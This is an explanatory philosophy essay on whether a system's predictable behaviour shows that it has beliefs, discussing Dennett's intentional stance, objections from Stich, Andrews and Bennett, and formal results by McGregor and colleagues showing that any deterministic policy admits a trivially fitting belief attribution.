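# Why predictable behaviour does not show that a system has beliefs

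## What do "predictable" and "has beliefs" mean?

Belief attribution is the practice of crediting a person, an animal or a machine with beliefs, mostly to explain or predict what they will do. It works well enough that some philosophers think having beliefs just is being predictable in a certain way. But many things are predictable, and most of them seem unlikely to have beliefs. Astronomers can forecast eclipses years ahead, for example, without supposing that the moon believes anything. Whether a system's predictability tells us anything about its beliefs depends on what "belief" and "predictable" mean, and the meaning of "predictable" is less straightforward than one might expect.

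### Belief, desire and action

To believe something is to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives everyday examples, such as believing that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. In this usage, the word implies neither doubt nor faith, and a person can believe something without thinking about it at the time. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, report a common view that such varied beliefs are unified by their role in producing action. Someone who believes something tends to act as if it were true.

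A desire can have the same content as a belief. Anna believes that it will rain, and the farmer next door wants it to rain. If the day stays dry, Anna's belief is false, but the farmer's desire is only unsatisfied, not mistaken. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, meaning that a belief ought to match the world and a desire need not.

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory identifies it with a disposition to act. Defenders of this theory often add a reference to belief, so that wanting something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without that addition, wanting something would mean only being disposed to bring it about, and a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Rival theories focus on pleasure,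 the appearance of goodness, attention or reward-based learning, but their defenders can also grant that people who want tea tend to make tea.

Anna takes an umbrella because she believes that it will rain, wants to stay dry, and believes that an umbrella keeps the rain off. More generally, a person who wants some outcome, believes that a certain action would bring it about, and has no stronger competing desire will typically form the intention to do it. If any of these conditions changes, the action may change too. If Anna enjoys getting wet, or thinks the umbrella has a hole in it, she leaves it at home even though she still believes that it will rain. The belief that it will rain therefore doesn't correspond to any one behaviour. An attribution is an observer's claim that a system has a particular belief or desire, and an observer who wants to explain an action usually has to make several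 attributions at once. A quite different set could also explain why Anna takes the umbrella, such as that she expects sunshine and wants to return it to a friend.

The same reasoning also gives forecasts. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows this can expect Jay to stay away. This is prediction through beliefs, in which an observer attributes beliefs and desires to a system and forecasts its behaviour by assuming that it acts sensibly on them.

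### Predictable to whom, and by what method?

A system has raw predictability if someone can reliably forecast its behaviour by any method. The method could be a tide table, a statistical fit to past data, a wiring diagram, or reasoning about what a person wants. Raw predictability is relative to the method and to the information the forecaster has.

A pseudo-random number generator is a program that takes a short starting value, the seed, and computes from it a long sequence that looks random. The glossary entry *pseudorandom number generator* from NIST, the US standards institute, explicitly describes the process as deterministic, meaning that the same seed always yields the same sequence. Generators built for cryptography must also be unpredictable to anyone who lacks the seed, which ordinary ones need not be. If two people watch the same cryptographic generator, the one who knows the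 algorithm and the seed can write down every number in advance, while the one who knows only the algorithm does no better than chance.

The example also shows that predictability differs from determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace famously expressed determinism by imagining an intelligence that knew all the forces and positions in the universe at one instant and could calculate the whole future from them. Human forecasters have imperfect measurements, and in a chaotic system tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, so they soon lose track of the system even if it is deterministic. Parts of the world could also be highly predictable without being deterministic. On the usual reading of quantum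 mechanics, a physicist can predict very accurately how much of a lump of radioactive material will remain in a year, but not which atom will decay next. For finite agents, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". Knowing that a system is deterministic therefore does not tell us whether anyone can forecast its behaviour, let alone whether the forecast would depend on attributing beliefs to it.

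### The three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known classification of methods of prediction in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguishes three "stances" that an observer can take towards the same object. From the physical stance, she predicts its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, she ignores most of the physics and assumes that the object works as designed. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do.

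An alarm clock illustrates the first two. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell from a casual look at the outside when the alarm will sound. The observer doesn't need to know whether a spring or a battery drives the clock, or whether its works are brass or silicon. They assume that it keeps roughly correct time and rings at the hour set on the dial. That assumption covers only designed behaviour. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the dial no longer helps, and the observer has to use physics to predict what the clock will do.

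Dennett's 1971 paper illustrates all three stances with a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one could in principle predict its move by tracing the input energy through every component until the machine printed the move, which he calls herculean and pointless. From the design stance, one would follow the program instruction by instruction, and the prediction would come true so long as nothing broke down. Dennett judged that the best programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, a human opponent can ask which move is best, given the goals and rules of the game and the information the computer has about the board, and expect the computer to make that move. This method is precarious because it fails if the machine breaks down, as the design stance does, and also if the machine works perfectly but plays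 badly.

In the 1981 paper Dennett lays out the intentional stance as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out, on the same grounds, which desires it ought to have.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs.

The method depends heavily on the word "ought", and Dennett gives rules for applying it. The observer assumes that the agent believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. She attributes a false belief only if it has a special history, such as a lie told by someone the agent trusted. She begins with basic desires, such as those for survival, food and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the agent believes to be the best means of satisfying them.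 She also starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and revises this downward as the evidence requires.

Dennett's 1971 paper gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. An observer assumes that the mouse is rational, believes there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right, and wants to eat and avoid danger. She predicts that it will go right. Dennett stresses that she doesn't need to know about maze experiments or this mouse's training. She bases her prediction on the mouse's situation and makes it before the mouse moves. The order matters because an observer who already knows what a thing will do can always invent a belief and a desire to fit, as Dennett does for a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is.

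Predictions made from the intentional stance are often coarse. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, and someone using the stance may only be able to narrow the prediction to those few. They won't be able to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though they may well be able to predict which side the politician will take. Anyone who claims that a system is "reliably predictable" therefore needs to state how detailed the predictions are, what method produces them, and what information they are based on.

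### Two accounts of what a belief is

Interpretationism is the view that having beliefs consists in behaving in ways that can suitably be interpreted by attributing beliefs and desires. Its two most prominent defenders are Dennett and Donald Davidson, who asked what an interpreter could work out about a speaker of a wholly unfamiliar language. In *Interpretivism*, the philosopher Alex Byrne gives an exact formulation of the idea he finds in both: a subject believes that *p* if and only if an ideal interpreter with the appropriate information would be disposed to attribute that belief to the subject. This equivalence is supposed to hold *a priori*, meaning that one can know it by reflecting on the concept of belief. In the version Byrne draws from Dennett, the ideal interpreter is an idealised human being who follows our ordinary practices of interpretation without ever misapplying them. She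 may know any ordinary evidence, even that the subject's ears are reddening, but she can't be given a list of the subject's beliefs, because that would make the formula empty. Later writers call Dennett's own view "interpretationism", but he used the word for a more relativist position, on which having a belief resembles having style and depends on what the observer is interested in. He did not accept that position as it stood. He holds that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

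Representationalists hold that to have a belief is to have an inner state that carries the belief's content and plays the right causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, then remembers it while watching a video about molluscs and tells a daughter. The stored representation is, or underlies, the belief, and it helps to cause the remark. A believer must also be able to use the representation to draw conclusions and to work out how to get what they want. Representationalists disagree about the form of the representation. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor took it to be a sentence in an inner "language of thought", while others have argued for something more like a map, on which moving one mountain changes many distances at once.

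The two accounts can agree about every ordinary person and still differ about an unfamiliar being. The same encyclopedia entry describes Rudolfo, an alien whose internal makeup is unknown. He steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and his behavioural dispositions are entirely normal by human standards. An interpretationist can already say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist will probably guess the same, but her guess is about what is in Rudolfo's head, and examining it could prove her wrong.

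### The inference and its two readings

The inference at issue runs as follows:

> Its behaviour is reliably predictable; therefore it has beliefs.

Someone who infers belief from predictable behaviour may mean that predictability is evidence of belief, as a footprint is evidence that somebody walked past. She may also mean that having beliefs consists in being predictable, as being a bachelor consists in being an unmarried man. Philosophers can likewise treat a person's disposition to act as though something were true either as a sign of the belief or as the belief itself. A representationalist can accept that predictability is evidence of belief but must deny that belief consists in it.

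The two readings face different objections. If the claim is that belief consists in predictability, one clear case of a predictable system without beliefs refutes it. If the claim is that predictability is evidence of belief, it can survive such exceptions. The strength of the evidence is the probability of finding such predictability in a system that has beliefs, divided by the probability of finding it in a system that has none. A ratio well above one makes predictability a good sign of belief, and a ratio of one makes it worthless as evidence. For raw predictability the ratio may be below one, since clocks and eclipses are much easier to forecast than people.

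Neither reading of this inference is Dennett's position, although people often run the two together. In 1981 he defined a believer as "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy", and the last four words are essential. He makes the dependence on a method plain with a joke about astrology. Suppose that horoscopes really did forecast what some people do. We could call those people "astrological systems", and the name would record which method worked on them. "Intentional system" is a name of the same kind. When someone reads the dial of an alarm clock and knows that it will ring at seven, the success belongs to the design stance and does nothing to qualify the clock as a believer. (Dennett does accept the thermostat as a limiting case, because the intentional stance works on it a little.)

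Dennett's position also hardened over the decade. In 1971 he wrote that his definition did not say that intentional systems "really have beliefs and desires", only that one can explain and predict their behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He was content to call the states ascribed to a chess computer "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", since the name makes no difference to the calculation. Byrne finds the claim of that paper somewhat obscure, with hints that the ascriptions are convenient but strictly mistaken. By 1981 Dennett held that anything the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. Only this later claim makes belief consist in a kind of predictability, and it requires much more than predictable behaviour, because the behaviour must be reliably predictable *through beliefs and desires*.

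The difference between the two premises is easy to miss with people, because one person can satisfy both. Suppose a woman has left for work at eight on each of the last two hundred mornings. Her neighbour can predict from this record alone that she will leave at eight tomorrow, just as he could predict a delivery van's arrival from its past arrivals. Now suppose the radio announces that the bridge on her route is closed. If he then expects her to leave early and take the ring road, he is relying on what she has heard and on her wish to arrive on time, because he could not have predicted the change from the record alone.

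## Which predictable systems seem to have no beliefs?

Pendulums, eclipses, alarm clocks, vending machines and lumps of radioactive material are among the easiest things to predict, and hardly anyone thinks they have beliefs. People use quite different information to predict each of them, but they never need to assume anything about what the system believes.

### What the forecasts use

For small swings, the period of a pendulum (the time it takes to swing there and back) is

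T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. A pendulum one metre long has a period of about 2 seconds, and one four metres long takes twice that. The forecaster measures a length and looks up a constant. She doesn't even need to weigh the bob, because its mass cancels out of the equation of motion. On a warm day a steel rod expands a little, and a clock that depends on it loses about five seconds a day for every ten degrees Celsius. If that spoils the forecast, it is because the forecaster used the wrong length. The pendulum hasn't made a mistake.

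Astronomers predict eclipses from the positions and velocities of the sun, earth and moon, together with the law of gravitation. An older method needs no theory of the moon, just a good enough list of past eclipse dates, because eclipses recur in a cycle of 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years, called the saros. The total eclipse that crossed Europe in August 1999 was followed one cycle later by the one that crossed the United States in August 2017. The location shifted because the cycle is about a third of a day longer than a whole number of days, so the earth had turned a further third of the way round.

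We more readily attribute beliefs to the alarm clock, because its dial can be wrong. If the hands are ten minutes slow, we may say at seven o'clock that the clock "thinks" it is ten to seven, and we correctly expect the alarm to ring late. But this prediction depends only on where the hands are, how far they are from the alarm setting, and whether the mechanism works. We can replace "it thinks it is ten to seven" with "its hands are at ten to seven" and make the same prediction. A forecaster may also consider the alarm's purpose, but that purpose belongs to the owner, who set it in order to wake up.

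A vending machine's behaviour depends on its past. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that sells a Coke for a dime (ten cents) and also accepts nickels (five cents). In state S1, a dime buys a Coke, and a nickel moves the machine into state S2. In S2, one more nickel buys a Coke. To predict what the machine will do, we need only know its present state and the next coin. Block described S2 as a low-level analogue of a desire for a nickel. Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks this comparison has no merit. A system with thoughts and wants does what it thinks will get it what it wants, and nothing the machine does in S2 is a way of getting a nickel. It just stays in S2 until somebody puts in a coin. An inner state can therefore record the past and affect future behaviour without being anything like a desire.

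Radioactive decay differs from these cases because the individual events are random. An atom of a radioactive isotope has an even chance of surviving the next half-life, however old it is. After three half-lives, the expected fraction left is ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth. That fraction is a poor forecast for a sample of eight atoms, which has about a one-in-three chance of having none left. In a sample of a million, however, the number left will usually be within a few hundred of 125,000, because most of the random variation cancels out. The physicist's forecast uses only the number of atoms, the half-life and the time elapsed.

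We could add a claim about beliefs to any of these forecasts, such as that the atoms know when to decay, but the calculation would give the same answer without it.

### Believers who are hard to forecast

Chess players and stock traders have beliefs, but their exact next moves are often impossible to forecast. Dennett concedes that the intentional stance is notoriously bad at predicting a trader's exact purchases and sales, though an observer may be very confident that a particular trader will not buy utilities today. Nobody concludes from a failed exact forecast that the trader has no opinions about the market.

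Sometimes a person's beliefs are the reason a forecast fails. A trader who thinks rivals are watching for a large order may split it into pieces of random size. A chess player who considers three openings equally good may roll a die to choose one, so that her opponent can't prepare. Someone who knew all their beliefs still couldn't predict the size of the trader's next order or the chess player's opening.

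These examples concern exact actions. Both people are predictable at the coarser level of detail that Dennett's definition requires, so neither is a counterexample to it. But the definition can't allow any level of detail, however coarse, because everything is predictable in some respect. A trader who falls off a ladder, for example, accelerates at a predictable rate. A requirement that everything meets can't help distinguish believers from non-believers.

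### When a believer reasons badly

Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the agent is rational, but people often aren't. This is Stephen Stich's main objection in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), a reprint of an essay from the early 1980s. An ideally rational agent has no contradictory beliefs and believes everything that follows from what it believes. Stich gives the counterexamples of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change, and an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin, either because he made a mistake in a hand calculation or because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Anyone who assumed perfect reasoning would have wrongly predicted the right change and the right setting of the controls, yet the boy and the astronaut have beliefs as clearly as anyone does. We even explain their mistakes by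 saying what they believed and where their reasoning went wrong, and Stich argues that such explanations make no sense for an ideally rational system.

Dennett replies that the observer can assume less than perfect rationality. She need only suppose that the agent is rational enough to draw the conclusions that matter for its present situation, not every possible conclusion. He grants that irrationality raises "particularly knotty problems" and sets them aside.

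How far this answers the objection depends on what "revising downward" involves. Stich finds two versions of the idea in Dennett's work. On what he calls the hard line, an observer whose prediction fails first looks for missing information or unusual goals. If the irrationality persists, she gives up the intentional stance and predicts from the design stance. Stich thinks this misdescribes how we think about the boy, because we assume straight away that he isn't yet good at sums. Nobody begins by supposing that he believes a 25-cent coin is worth 23 cents, or that he is a cheat. On the soft line, the observer uses a model of a reasoner with specific faults of memory or inference, and learns by observation which faults a given person has.

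The soft line seems more plausible, and it can yield real predictions. Suppose a teacher notices that a pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. She can predict that he will answer 26 to 52 − 38, instead of 14. Her prediction depends on what he believes, including that the question is 52 − 38 and that he should subtract. It also depends on a fault that she discovered by watching him and could not have predicted from a theory of rationality. In passages that Stich quotes, Dennett accepts that people learn a great deal about one another in this way, but he insists that they add it to a framework of rational norms. He also says that if psychologists ever made such generalisations about human lapses rigorous, they would turn them into predictions from the design or physical stance.

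Stich thinks that we can do without the ideal of rationality. On his account, we measure other people against ourselves, so we easily understand mistakes that we might make too. He contrasts these with the case of Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto says that he saw the light and remembered the instruction, but that it never occurred to him to give the order. We suspect a hidden motive, because we can't imagine being irrational in that way. Whichever account is right, if a forecast that assumes good reasoning fails, that is only weak evidence that the system has no beliefs, because it may have beliefs and reason badly from them.

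### Predicting people without mentioning their beliefs

Philosophers call our ordinary understanding of other people "folk psychology", and many have assumed that it consists mainly of attributing beliefs and desires. In *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that this is too narrow. She says we more often think about other people in terms of their emotions, personality, past behaviour and place in society, and use all of these to predict what they will do.

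Andrews, in *Reading people or reading minds*, contrasts two Sherlock Holmes stories, and only in the first does Holmes's plan depend on attributing a particular belief and desire. Holmes wants to find a photograph that Irene Adler has hidden. He reasons that she wants to keep it safe and knows where it is, so he makes her house appear to be on fire and watches where she reaches. In the second story, a respectable gentleman, Neville St. Clair, has disappeared after someone saw him at the window of an opium den. Holmes starts from the fact that St. Clair isn't the sort of man who takes opium, and looks for an explanation that fits his character.

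Andrews, Spaulding and Westra (2020), in *Introduction to Folk Psychology*, describe Heidi Maibom's example of a customer who predicts what a waiter will do from knowing what waiters are supposed to do. Maibom points out that the customer's guesses about the waiter's beliefs, right or wrong, make little difference to the prediction. If the waiter sat down at the table and started eating the food, the customer might need to ask what he was thinking. Similarly, an observer can expect a driver to stop at a red light because the rule requires it.

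We can sometimes predict what a person with a false belief will do whether or not we attribute that belief to them. In one psychological test, Sally leaves a ball in a box, Anne moves it to a cupboard while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look. Psychologists often treat the answer "in the box" as evidence that the child attributes a false belief to Sally. Andrews, in *Pluralistic Folk Psychology*, suggests that the child may only have learned that people look for things where they left them. When she and Peter Verbeek asked children to explain their answers, none of the three-year-olds and only 15% of the four- and five-year-olds said anything that could count as attributing a belief. Most mentioned details of the situation. This evidence is only suggestive, since young children may use an idea that they can't yet put into words. Andrews also cites experiments by Ian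 Apperly and colleagues, in which adults took slightly longer to answer questions about what a person believed than about where an object was. The delay suggests that adults don't keep track of beliefs automatically, but it doesn't show how often they use beliefs to predict behaviour.

Predictions from character are more contentious. Evan Westra, one of Andrews's co-authors, holds that calling someone generous already says something about their mind, such as that they tend to want to help and to believe that doing favours is good. If so, a prediction based on generosity relies indirectly on beliefs and desires. Andrews had argued earlier, in *It's in your nature* (2008), that traits are not identical to beliefs or desires, and that we sometimes predict people from traits they wouldn't endorse, which therefore couldn't be their reasons for acting. Even if Westra is right about traits, his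 point doesn't extend to every method of prediction. A neighbour who expects a woman to leave for work at eight because she always has isn't relying on her character.

The waiter and the woman have beliefs whether or not anyone uses them in a forecast, so a forecaster's method doesn't determine what kind of system he is dealing with. The method can also wrongly suggest that a system has beliefs. Dennett recalls an electrician who explained how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Few people would take the usefulness of this advice as proof that lightning has beliefs.

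### The four combinations

We can sort the examples by whether the behaviour is predictable and whether the system seems to have beliefs. "Predictable" here means that people can reliably forecast the specific behaviour named, using information they can realistically obtain.

| | Seems to have beliefs | Seems to have no beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | A woman's departure for work; a waiter's conduct on duty | A pendulum's period; an eclipse; an alarm clock's ring; a vending machine's output; the total left in a radioactive sample |
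| **Not predictable** | A chess player's exact next move; a trader's next order | Which atom in the sample will decay next |

If the pendulum has no beliefs, predictability alone is not enough for belief. The chess player shows that predictability isn't necessary either, at least for predictions as detailed as the ones in the table.

The table doesn't show how common each combination is, so we can't use it to judge whether predictability is useful evidence of belief. The predictable swing of a one-metre pendulum is not evidence of belief, because the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity fix its period at about two seconds whether or not it has beliefs.

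### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Some people attribute minds much more widely than this and could object to the right-hand column of the table. Dennett is willing to say that a clam believes there is danger about, and that some varieties of apple tree are cautious about concluding that it is spring. He admits that such attributions are a mixed collection that includes useful metaphors and perhaps "outright frauds", but he thinks it would be hopeless to try to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those that we merely treat as if they did. Panpsychists go further and hold that mind, or at least some form of experience, is present throughout nature. Dennett and the panpsychists may both think that "the clock seems to have no beliefs" simply asserts what is in dispute.

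The claim about evidence, though, requires only that our ability to predict clocks gives no reason to attribute beliefs to them, not proof that they lack minds. Dennett and panpsychists can both accept this, because neither needs to argue from the formula for the pendulum. Dennett credits the clam with a belief because treating it as a believer helps a little in predicting it, and he would not accept predictability by just any method as a substitute. Panpsychists usually argue from the nature of consciousness or matter, and their conclusions are mostly about experience rather than belief.

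Bennett makes the stronger claim that simple systems don't have thoughts and wants. He thinks we may explain a range of behaviour by beliefs and desires only if this brings together cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal looking for food may run, climb, dig or keep still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. In each case, the animal has evidence that a certain action will get it food, and does it. A chameleon catching a fly may look similar, but it fails Bennett's condition if one simple mechanism links the position of the fly to the movement of the tongue. Bennett expects thoughtful people who learn of such a mechanism to react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" The condition applies whether or not the observer knows about the mechanism, and Bennett allows for borderline cases. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature could have only one way of catching flies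 and still act on its thoughts. Bennett agrees, provided that the creature responds to a wide enough variety of clues. His condition explains why the clock and the vending machine seem to have no beliefs, but someone who rejects it can still accept the weaker claim about evidence.

The objection is more serious when the question is whether belief *consists in* predictability, because a counterexample then has to be a system that really has no beliefs. A defender of that view could insist that the pendulum does have beliefs, but she would then have to say what it believes. Its length of one metre and period of two seconds don't favour one answer over another. The pendulum might believe that it is a metre long, or that the lowest point of its swing is the best place to be, and the forecast would be the same. So even if pendulums do have beliefs, their predictability can't be what makes them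 believe one thing rather than another.

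## Why is it not enough that a story about beliefs fits the behaviour?

Dennett points out that one could explain why a lectern in a lecture room stays where it is by treating it as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Such an agent would stay put, so the prediction is always correct. He says that if this makes the lectern a believer, then anything is one.

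Dennett gives two reasons for not counting the lectern as a believer. Attributing a belief and a desire to it adds no predictive power, because everyone in the room already knew that it would do nothing. He had also tailored the belief and the desire to fit that knowledge, in what he calls "a quite unprincipled way". An interpretation is trivial if it is made to fit known behaviour and predicts nothing new.

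Choosing a story to fit behaviour we already know about isn't always a mistake, because the story may still predict something new. A detective may try one motive after another until she finds one that fits six burglaries, then use it to predict where the seventh will happen. The lectern's supposed beliefs never predict anything we didn't already know. They also break Dennett's own rules for attributing beliefs, which depend on what the system has experienced. The lectern has no senses, so it couldn't have learned where the civilised world is or been misled about it.

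Suppose two porters carry the lectern down to the cellar. An agent that wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world ought to resist, or at least try to get back, and the lectern does neither. But someone who likes the story can keep it by saying that the lectern now believes the cellar is the centre, that it thinks resistance is useless, or that it has stopped caring.

### Belief and desire are inferred together

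An animal's behaviour shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, concludes that an observer has to work out both at once. He sees a danger in this, because if an attributed desire doesn't fit the behaviour, the observer can change the attributed belief until it does, or the other way round. His example is an animal that screams piercingly at an eagle. An observer could say that the animal wanted to eat the eagle and thought the scream would make it fall dead. This explanation fits the behaviour, and Bennett wants a more disciplined reason for rejecting it than its absurdity.

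He proposes two constraints. The observer must link the beliefs she attributes to facts about the animal's surroundings, using a theory of what the animal is sensitive to that she can check separately. The desires she attributes must also stay fairly constant, unless she can point to a change in the animal's condition. For example, an animal that wanted food an hour ago may not want it now if it has gorged itself since.

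Together these constraints count against the story that the animal screams at the eagle because it wants to eat it and believes screaming will kill it. If the animal has screamed at eagles before, it has seen them fly on, so it has had every chance to learn that screaming doesn't kill them. If it wants to eat eagles, it should still want to when it is hungry tomorrow, and an experimenter can test this by offering it a dead one. The lectern fails the first constraint because it isn't sensitive to any evidence about where the civilised world is.

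Bennett's second constraint depends on his view that evolution has produced no animals whose basic desires change quickly and without outward sign. Nobody could predict or explain what such an animal did. Someone observing a machine has less reason to rule out such changes, because its designer could have given it almost any goal, including one that changes every minute.

### A belief story for every system

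In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) work out mathematically what happens if we drop these constraints and ask only that the story fit the behaviour. Their framework, a simplified analogue of Dennett's intentional stance, covers treating a system *as if* it were an agent. They take no position on whether a real agent would need something more.

They begin with the system's policy, the full rule for what it does after every possible history of inputs. At each time step, the system receives one of a finite set of inputs and produces one of a finite set of outputs, perhaps partly at random. Someone who knows the policy knows more than she could learn by watching the system, because the policy also covers inputs the system never receives.

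The observer then imagines an environment that takes in the system's outputs and sends back inputs, with whatever probabilities the observer chooses. At each step the environment may also emit a success signal, which the system can't detect. The system's supposed goal is for this signal to occur at least once. The imagined environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings, because it represents the world as the system supposedly takes it to be. It therefore combines an attributed belief with an attributed desire, and McGregor and colleagues say, much as Bennett does, that behaviour alone doesn't let us separate the two. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to recover an agent's goal from its behaviour, usually avoid part of this problem by assuming they know the environment.

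Write S(π, ε) for the probability that policy π achieves success at least once in environment ε. The policy is optimal for ε if no other policy does better:

S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every policy π′.

When a system's policy is optimal for an environment, the system does exactly what an ideally rational agent with the attributed belief and goal might do. McGregor and colleagues then call the attribution "permissible". The policy is uniquely optimal if every other policy does strictly worse.

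Their first result is that every system has at least one permissible attribution. McGregor, timorl and Virgo's companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves this using one environment, which it calls "doom", where success never occurs whatever the system does. Every policy scores zero there, so every policy is optimal, including that of a device that answers by tossing a coin. Any system therefore behaves as a rational agent might if it believed that nothing it did could make any difference.

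That story fits everything equally well, so we learn nothing about any particular system from it. A more demanding observer could ask for an environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one. The second result is that such an environment exists exactly when the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output after the same history.

### A device that "must answer exactly so"

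Suppose a device always answers A to input 0 and B to input 1. The observer imagines an environment that chooses each input by a fair coin toss. In this environment, each correct answer leads to success with probability 1/2, but a single wrong answer makes success impossible from then on.

If the device keeps to its rule, the chance that it has not succeeded after n steps is (1/2)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the device eventually succeeds with probability 1. A rival that makes its first error at step 3 gets only two chances. Both fail with probability 1/4, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. In general, a rival that makes its first error at step n succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. If that error comes at step 21, the shortfall is only about one in a million, but it is never zero, so any rival that might err does worse than the device.

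The inputs have to be random for this to work. A rival that errs only if the third input is 1 fails when neither earlier chance brings success and that input is 1. This has probability 1/4 × 1/2, so the rival succeeds with probability 7/8. If the environment never sent a 1 at that step, the rival would never err and would do as well as the device. The chance of success after each correct answer also has to be strictly between 0 and 1. If it were 1, nothing after the first answer would matter, and if it were 0, neither the device nor any rival could succeed. McGregor and colleagues use 3/4 in their proof, but any value in between would work.

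In the framework's terms, then, the device is an agent that believes it must answer exactly as it does or lose any chance of success. The same construction works for any rule. An observer could attribute such a belief to a device that answers B to 0 and A to 1, or to one that ignores its inputs and prints the digits of π. She could also attribute to the vending machine the belief that it must release a Coke after every ten cents or fail forever.

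The construction doesn't work for a device that behaves randomly. Suppose a device tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, and in some environment one policy succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.6. The device succeeds with probability 0.7, so always using the better policy would do better. If the two policies did equally well, the device would only match them. McGregor and colleagues show that any random policy is a mixture of other policies in this way. A mixture can't do better than the best policy in it, so a random policy can be optimal but can't be the only optimal one.

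### What a perfect fit is worth as evidence

For every deterministic system, there is a story about beliefs that fits its behaviour and no other. Such a story exists whether or not the system has beliefs, so its existence is not evidence that the system has them.

A chess player who rolls a die to choose between three openings has a partly random policy, so no environment makes it uniquely optimal. If the clock beside the board is deterministic, some environment does make its policy uniquely optimal, so a test based on this kind of fit would favour the clock over the player.

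McGregor and colleagues' second result is that an observer cannot tell whether a system is an agent by checking whether its behaviour is optimal. They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and regard it as a challenge for statistical methods that compare agent models of a system with device models.

Observing the system for longer doesn't help. The story about the lectern was at least hard to maintain in the cellar, because Dennett had fitted it to one fact about the lectern. The observer of the A-and-B device builds her story from the device's whole policy, so nothing the device does could count against the story. She can't use it to predict the device's behaviour either, because she must already know what the device will do in every case before she can write down the imagined environment.

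The theorems don't show that the device has no beliefs, or that all belief stories are equally bad. Someone who knew a person's complete policy could write a useless story about her too, and the useful ones would still be useful. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies which attributions are consistent with the behaviour, but not which are better or more natural. They call a way to make that distinction a crucial missing component, because Dennett's idea was that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, and picks out real patterns in their behaviour. They doubt that it would often, if ever, be fruitful to explain a real agent by its belief that it must act exactly as it does.

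Simplicity is an obvious way to rank attributions. Bennett compares two hypotheses about an animal that can handle the numbers one to three. The first is that it has no concept of four. The second is that it has the concept, but some obstacle prevents it from using the concept except to compare groups of four with other groups. He constructs the hypotheses so that both predict the same behaviour, and prefers the first unless something else we know about the animal's mind justifies the extra concept and obstacle. By the same reasoning, we should prefer the plain rule "A to 0, B to 1" to the story about the A-and-B device, because the story contains the whole rule, adds a belief and a goal, and predicts nothing more.

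McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in the limits of real agents. They adapt a problem about an absent-minded driver, who wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed any. If he continues at each exit with probability p, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2. If he always continues, or always turns off, he never succeeds. The only optimal policy for a driver without memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit. So when we compare a system only with others that share its limits, a uniquely optimal policy no longer has to be deterministic. Whether this could separate good attributions of belief from trivial ones is an open question, and McGregor and colleagues say they have only made a start on it.

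Even with a ranking, the framework couldn't distinguish between beliefs that describe the same state of the world. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, someone believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but not that this number squared is 49. Seven is the only number of biscuits whose square is 49, so the framework can't attribute one belief without the other. Attributing a belief in this framework means claiming that the system acts consistently with it, not that it thinks about the matter in any particular way.

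### When the story must also match the inside

If the observer has only behaviour to go on, it adds nothing to require that the attributed beliefs also change sensibly as the system receives new information. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible after any further inputs and outputs. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, except that the agent must reason as if it had not yet succeeded, because its next action matters only in that case. The A-and-B device meets the requirement because at every step the observer can still attribute to it the belief that it must answer exactly as it does.

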